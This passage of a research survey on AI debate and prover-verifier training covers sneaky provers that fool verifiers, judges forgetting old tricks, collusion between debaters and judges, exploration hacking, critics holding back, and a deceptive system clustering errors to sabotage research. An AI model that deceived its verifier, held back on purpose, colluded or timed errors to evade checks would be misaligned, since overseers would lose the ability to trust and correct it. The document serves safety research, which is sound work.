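Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers from five rounds by training new, purely sneaky provers against them with three rewards. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. When the verifier's pretraining compute was a hundredth of the prover's, no attack succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the last round when it was a thousandth. The researchers warn that these attacks are far from a complete test.

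The verifier's size relative to the prover mattered too. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. This is a reason to be cautious about using a copy of the debaters' model as the judge.

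The verifier could also learn to recognise the writer's style instead of checking the solution, as a critic trained on planted flaws could. With the reward described above, a small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last. With another reward, which put being correct or incorrect, depending on the role, ahead of being convincing, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. A debate judge could also learn to rely on style if honest and deceptive debaters sound different.

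Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to check each solution. They excluded four whose answers were no better than guessing and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

The contractors became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, making a verifier more robust also produces a prover whose errors people miss more often. The sneaky and helpful provers share weights, so a developer who deploys the helpful prover also deploys the sneaky prover's skill at hiding errors.

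### Later work on training both sides

In the OpenAI experiment, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss of accuracy in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by training one model to solve problems, then another to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. A sneaky version of the second model tried to defend wrong answers. On grade-school mathematics, the combined system answered 56.9% of problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. The sneaky model needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

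Updating the debater and judge together can give them an incentive to collude. *V₁* (2026) trains a single model to write and verify solutions, and describes the risk of an "empty solution loop", in which the model writes blank or obviously wrong solutions because the verifier earns reward for rejecting them. This can happen if the verifier trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong. A debater that shares weights with an updated judge could have a similar incentive to make bad arguments easy to spot, leaving the judge with no practice on subtle ones.

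Some recent methods train the verifier with few or no labelled answers. *CoVerRL* (2026) has a model answer each problem many times and uses the most common answer as the label. The verifier learns from the contrast between majority and minority answers, then helps filter out majority answers that look wrong. By the end of training, about 90% of the labels were right, compared with 70% for a method that relied on the majority alone. *Sci-CoE* (2026) starts from a few labelled science problems, then trains a solver and a verifier together without labels.

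### Anthropic's trained judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a plan by researchers at Anthropic and New York University to train a judge specifically for debate. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a question. The judge trains extensively on debates by a fixed population of debaters, using questions with known answers, and the debaters also train by self-play. The judge may leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case, which is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments.

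For the first results, the debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Training rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in that debater's answer and taught the judge to predict the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions held out from training. The blind judge saw the questions and answer choices but no arguments.

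| Training steps | Judge | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge's lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 points to 11, so it had learned to use the arguments better. Its accuracy also fell less when the dishonest debater was the stronger one, though the drop was still considerable. Making both debaters stronger did not clearly improve its accuracy.

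This experiment tested only part of the plan. The judge trained alongside changing debaters instead of a fixed population. The debaters also never saw each other's arguments, so the results don't show whether a trained judge rewards a critic for finding flaws. As a more informative next step, Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on several tasks, freezing it, and then training new debaters on a task the judge had never seen. No published result from that test is known.

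A fixed population of debaters would keep old tricks in the judge's training data, but the developer would have to add new members to cover new tricks, as in a debate league.

### How a judge forgets

Suppose a judge accepts invented quotations and any arithmetic that is stated confidently. Debaters first learn to invent quotations. The developer retrains the judge on those debates, and the debaters switch to false arithmetic. If the next update uses only the latest debates, the judge sees no invented quotations and may start to accept them again. The debaters can then go back to inventing quotations.

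An updated judge can miss tricks from earlier rounds whether the developer continues training the previous judge or starts again from the original model. Further training can make the previous judge forget what it learned, while a judge trained from the original model never learns about old tricks unless the new data include them.

Kim and Lee mixed data from all rounds but gave each round twice the weight of the one before. A trick that debaters last used ten rounds ago would appear in only about one example in 2,000. Weighting all rounds equally, as in the OpenAI experiment, keeps old tricks common for longer, but leaves a smaller share of the data for new ones as rounds accumulate.

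In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared several remedies, though not in debate. They trained a small language model against a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. They retrained the reward model in each of four rounds, with a much larger model standing in for human opinion. Retraining on all the data collected so far worked best. Using only the latest data led to worse replies, but was still clearly better than never updating. Gains diminished after three rounds, and the trained model still exploited the reward model to some extent under every method.

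Most of the benefit of cumulative data may have come from the amount of data rather than from training on old tricks, since by the fourth round that reward model had four times as much. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount constant and sampled from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest data alone. A debate developer would learn more by testing each new judge on tricks from every earlier round.

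Combining old and new reward models helped less than using cumulative data. With the smaller reward models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the latest model. With models about twice as large, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of cumulative data by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score could help catch deception, because an argument would have to satisfy every judge. In debate, however, a spurious critique could then succeed by fooling just one judge.

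A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Debate training rewards arguments that exploit these shared errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse panels may reduce this risk. It adds that few experiments have tried panels in debate.

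Held-out attacks can test an updated judge just as they can test a critic, with the same limits. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a prover instructed to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions before a weaker verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know about the instruction. The verifier accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. That share rose to 9.1% when the prover also had to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. These figures are not an upper bound for a prover trained against the same verifier.

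After updating the judge, developers also have to decide which version of the debaters to train next. When Wolf and colleagues continued training a model that had already learned to exploit its reward model, the model often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original model in each round worked most reliably. In debate, restarting would remove a critic's habit of bluffing, but also any skill it had gained at detecting deception. A developer could instead return to the checkpoint that scored best at finding planted flaws.

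### Where the labels come from

The main objection to retraining the judge is that it requires labeled answers, which are available where oversight is least needed. If a developer knows the answers, it can reward the proposer for being right without using debate. On the questions that debate is meant for, the developer can't tell which of the judge's verdicts to correct. Kirchner and colleagues name the need for known answers as a limitation of their method.

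One reply is that a judge can learn on questions with checkable answers and apply its skill to other questions. The evidence so far covers only transfer between similar questions. Kirchner and colleagues showed that solutions written to satisfy a small verifier also became easier for people to check, but all the problems were of the same kind. Radhakrishnan's judge improved on new questions from the dataset it had trained on. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same research programme, Samuel Bowman calls transfer to harder and less familiar subjects "a big open question".

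What a judge learns from reading tasks may not transfer easily to other kinds of questions. Michael notes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate helped judges in reading tasks, but that an earlier DeepMind study found no benefit on question sets where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Those judges were not trained for debate, so the result doesn't refute transfer. But a judge that has learned to check quotations against a story may have little to rely on in a dispute about a chemical reaction.

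Another reply is to give the judge a modest number of careful human verdicts on the hard questions themselves, but people make mistakes too. In the experiment Bowman describes, human judges practised for months on debates between people and were right about 84% of the time in the later stages. They confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases. He expects careful judges to learn to avoid most fallacies with enough correction, but says the approach fails if some blind spots can't be trained away.

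A small set also contains few examples of any one trick. Suppose a developer collects 500 human verdicts and ten of the debates involve a certain deceptive argument. If people miss it half the time, the judge gets five correctly labeled examples and five incorrectly labeled ones, and learns almost nothing about it. Michael expects debate to need a much larger set of human feedback, on the scale that companies already collect to train their chatbots.

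Labels based on agreement, as in *CoVerRL*, don't require human verdicts but are weakest against deception. Honest mistakes often differ from one attempt to the next, so the most common answer is useful evidence of the correct one. But a deceptive proposer can give the same false answer every time. Majority voting would then label that answer correct, and retraining on the label could teach the judge to reject the critic's valid objections.

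## Deciding when to stop training, and keeping the skill in deployment

What a developer needs to know before it stops training the debaters depends on how it will use them. If it deploys only the proposer's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues plan to, it doesn't need the critic after training. If the critic will continue checking answers, it has to keep its skill throughout deployment.

### What the developer has to show

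Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, want the critic to keep checking. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, in this case research inside an AI company. Their sketch is the fullest account of what a developer would have to show. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

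The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, so neither debater could earn much more with any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

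The claims about equilibrium and deployment both depend on how well the critic detects deception. If the proposer could gain by deceiving the current critic, training has not reached a global equilibrium. If the critic gets worse after training reaches equilibrium, the error rate can rise. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument for claims like these with current techniques.

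### Why a flat reward curve is not enough

Buhl and colleagues treat flat reward curves and reasonable outputs as evidence only of a local equilibrium, because the models learn from the arguments they happen to produce during training. Suppose a deceptive argument would fool the critic every time, but the proposer writes it only once in a million attempts. A run with 300,000 proposals would have a 26% chance of including it at all. The reward curve would probably look the same whether or not such an argument existed.

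The debaters may also never stop improving. UK AISI posted a version of the sketch on a forum for AI researchers, where one reader expected further training to keep producing better debaters, as measured by matches between them. Training would then have no natural stopping point, and the developer would need another way to decide how good the debaters have to be.

### Exploration hacking

A model might also be exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a strategy that would be rewarded. UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a debater that could find a counterargument to a flawed argument but avoids doing so, which leads to a wrong verdict.

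*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two conditions. The first is that the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants on a significant part of the training questions, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The second is that the model is capable of the behaviour, because a similar prompt or a small change to its weights would bring it out.

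A developer cannot rule out exploration hacking from the shape of the reward curve, because the effect on the curve depends on how much high-reward behavior the model avoids. If the model avoids all of it, the curve stays flat and training seems to have failed. If the model avoids only some of it, the curve can rise and then level off well below the maximum reward. The curve can even come close to the maximum while the model learns something the developer did not intend.

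Neither condition requires intent, although exploration hacking is deliberate. A critic that is just out of practice could meet both if some deceptive arguments remained in its training and a small change to its weights would restore the skill. A test based on these conditions might therefore flag either problem. The developer would still have to find out which problem the critic has, because fresh examples should help one that is out of practice but might do little for one that is deliberately holding back.

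Researchers do not yet know whether exploration hacking happens unless they deliberately produce it. Jang and colleagues built test models that resisted training, and found that they could detect these simple forms of resistance by monitoring the models or adding noise to their weights. They also found that leading models could reason about holding back when they knew enough about their training, but were less likely to act on such plans. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that training restores a critic's suppressed skill at detecting lies slowly even under a perfect judge, and more slowly under weaker ones. A developer who discovers late in training that its critic is missing flaws should not count on a little more debate training to fix the problem.

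### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues want developers to obtain an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards from unexplored strategies. The advantage is that developers don't have to define or detect scheming. In the forum discussion, one of the sketch's writers explained that a guarantee would also help against collusion, because a critic that hides a flaw to help the proposer gives up the reward for pointing it out. Evidence that the critic isn't passing up such rewards is therefore evidence against collusion.

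The guarantee depends on the quality of the rewards. If spurious critiques earn higher rewards than real ones, a critic that explores thoroughly will find the spurious ones.

The guarantee also has to cover both the proposer and the critic. While every proposal is honest, a critic that has forgotten how to catch deception loses no reward, but the proposer misses reward it could now win by deceiving. If the guarantee covered deceptive strategies the proposer hasn't tried, it would show that the critic can still deter them, at least at that checkpoint.

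Buhl and colleagues suggest six kinds of evidence:

- Train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and use it to judge whether the debaters have run out of promising strategies.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best one. The improvement gives a lower bound on what a model should be able to discover with more training.
- Use formal explanations of the model's internal workings to estimate whether training levelled off because it reached equilibrium or because it failed to explore.
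- Analyse how the model responds to small perturbations, using singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible weights. The aim is to find out whether some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
- Study models built to exploration hack, and use the results to argue that the real model is unlikely to do so.
- Freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably not exploration hacking.

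Taking the best of many attempts is probably the easiest method to try today. Suppose a trusted critic finds a certain flaw in 15% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 finds it. A debate-trained critic that finds the same flaw only 40% of the time has clear room to improve. But the developer has to supply the flaw and recognise which attempt found it. If the developer instead keeps the attempt that wins the most votes, it will measure persuasion as well as detection.

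Training the critic against a frozen proposer has a different weakness. A critic that avoids certain objections may keep avoiding them, so the proposer's reward would stay the same even if those objections could have lowered it. If the frozen proposer is honest, this test also can't show whether the critic has become worse at detecting deception through lack of practice. To test that, the developer has to freeze the critic and train a new opponent to deceive it.

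None of this amounts to a guarantee yet. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust one, call this a major gap, and strongly expect that closing it will take new methods for looking inside models. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but call this view "mostly a hunch". In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the same research programme, Pfau suggests testing whether performance that looks converged holds up when the weights change slightly, but says researchers are "pretty far" from learning-theory results that would support this.

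One reader of the version that UK AISI posted argued that a complete solution may be nearly as hard as alignment, because it would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, even a password it would never produce by trial and error. The reader thought that handling particular cases at particular levels of capability was very feasible. Such a limited result would already be useful for the critic's skill. A developer might be able to show that a proposer gains nothing from the kinds of deception the developer has tested, without claiming anything about other kinds.

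### Choosing a checkpoint

Training for longer gives the debaters more time to explore, but it isn't always the cautious choice. Once the proposer has stopped deceiving, more training also gives the critic more time to forget how to detect deception, and the reward curves might not show that loss.

Without an exploration guarantee, the developer has to rely on the tests it ran during training. It can reasonably stop when the judge's verdicts on questions with known answers no longer improve, then look for the checkpoint where the critic was hardest to deceive. For example, the proposer may be best after round 200 and the critic after round 120. The developer can deploy that pair even if the two roles shared weights during training, because each checkpoint is a complete model. It would have to test them together first, since these two versions have never debated each other.

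### Training during deployment

Even a pair of debaters at equilibrium may behave differently in deployment, because the questions will change and because a model may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose online training. The models debate every answer the research agent gives and every action it takes, on questions such as whether the answer is true or the action is the right next step. Every k steps, the developer updates the models on the results, with the same rewards as before, so the pressure to be truthful continues throughout deployment.

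Some bad decisions will take effect before the next update, so the plan works only if the developer can afford them. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to the value of the outcome, k the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would achieve, within

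O(ρk√T),

which means at most some constant times ρ × k × √T.

The total loss is the sum of the differences between each decision and the one an aligned system would have made, assuming that everything goes well afterwards. Keeping this sum small is a standard problem in online learning. A learner that keeps updating on its results falls behind the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows only with √T, where T is the number of decisions. When the questions change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts.

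This argument assumes that training rewards the right answers. Debate doesn't always do this, so Buhl and colleagues mention in a footnote that the bound should have a second term, ρε′T. The table shows both terms for ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, with the constants set to 1.

| Decisions | Loss from learning late | Loss from wrong rewards | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 |
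| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0.02 |

With 10,000 decisions the bound is worthless, because it allows the system to get every one of them wrong. It becomes useful as the deployment goes on, but the average loss it allows never falls below 0.01 per decision. More updates can't remove this remaining loss, because it comes from updates that reward errors. If the critic's skill declined enough to raise ε′ to 5%, the allowed loss from wrong rewards over 100 million decisions would grow from 1 million to 5 million.

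The proof of the bound also doesn't cover language models, because it requires a convex loss function (one shaped like a bowl, so the learner can't get stuck in a local minimum). Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

Whether research inside an AI company is low-stakes is debatable. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent could not get away with that many in one run. Suppose a run has 500 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 20. The average run then contains five errors, well below Z. But a system that makes no errors in three runs and 20 in the fourth has the same error rate, and its fourth run reaches Z. A limit on the average error rate is reassuring only if errors don't cluster, and a deceptive system has a reason to cluster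 them.

In the forum discussion, one of the sketch's writers agreed that the low-stakes claim is its weakest part. The agent might interfere with the online training or persuade people to relax the arrangements. Christiano adds that even if every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Pfau has a similar worry, that a model could give answers that are each reasonable but together steer researchers away from a direction the model is hiding. A critic that checks whether each answer is true would not detect this steering.

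### Whether honest answers keep the critic in practice

If debate training has worked, nearly all answers in deployment are honest. Buhl and colleagues don't discuss whether a critic that debates such answers can still catch deceptive ones. No known experiment has tested this, so what follows is inference.

Brown and colleagues, in a companion piece to their experiments, list what has to happen for reinforcement learning to correct a fault. The training has to include inputs that bring the fault out. The model has to do better than usual on some of them, this has to change its reward, the reward has to change its weights, and the improvement has to carry over to other inputs. If any of these steps fails, the fault can survive, even if the model isn't trying to preserve it. They were writing about bad behaviour that persists through training, but the same reasoning applies to a critic that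 overlooks deception, because nothing in its training brings that fault out if all the answers are honest.

Continuing online training does not by itself prevent the critic's skill from declining. If one deployed answer in a thousand is deceptive, the skill eventually settles at 0.02 under the illustrative rule for practice and forgetting. The real decline could be much smaller, because a critic that works on hard research questions would also get practice from honest mistakes.

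Online training can still help once deception returns. If the critic catches a new trick in 2% of its attempts, about 15% of groups of eight critiques contain at least one success, and the critic can learn from those. The judge will accept some deceptive answers in the meantime, which is tolerable in a low-stakes setting. But if the critic never catches the trick, the judge will keep accepting the deceptive answers, and online training will make deception more common by rewarding the proposer for writing them.

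The developer can add a quota of deceptive proposals to the debates so that the critic's practice doesn't depend on real deception, as long as these proposals never reach users. The developer can also test the critic on planted flaws after every update and restore an earlier version if its score drops too far.

Freezing the critic would keep it from forgetting, but also from learning to catch new tricks. A compromise is to run a frozen copy alongside the updated critic and have people examine a sample of the answers where the two disagree. If the frozen copy keeps finding real flaws that the updated critic misses, online training is eroding the skill.

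### Debating the same answer several times

Buhl and colleagues propose a stricter check for the finished research paper. The developer trains a version of the model as a checker, which debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developer then runs several debates and uses the paper only if all of them end in the paper's favour.

Suppose the paper contains a flaw and each debate misses it with probability 0.3. If the debates are independent, five in a row will all miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so repeating the debate would make a mediocre critic very reliable.

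But the five debates use the same critic. Suppose it always finds the same 70% of flaws and has lost the ability to find the other 30%. Five debates, or even fifty, would then miss the same 30% of flaws as a single debate.

A developer who knows only the average miss rate can't tell these cases apart, but can run five debates on each of 200 planted flaws and count the flaws that the critic misses in all five. The expected count is about 0.5 if the misses are independent, and 60 if the critic has lost part of its skill as described.

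A real critic will probably fall in between. If it can't find 10% of flaws at all and misses each of the others 30% of the time, one debate misses 37% of flaws and five debates miss 10.2%. The figure stays above 10% however many debates the developer adds. AI judges may also err consistently on the same questions, as Brown and colleagues suggest but have not tested.

Repeating debates also increases the chance of rejecting a sound paper. If each debate wrongly rejects a sound paper 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, at least one of five debates will reject a sound paper 41% of the time. A developer can therefore gain more from a few debates with different critics than from many with the same one. The critics could be earlier checkpoints or models from another family, chosen because they miss different planted flaws. The random picks in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also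 add independence, since they don't rely on the critic's detection skill.
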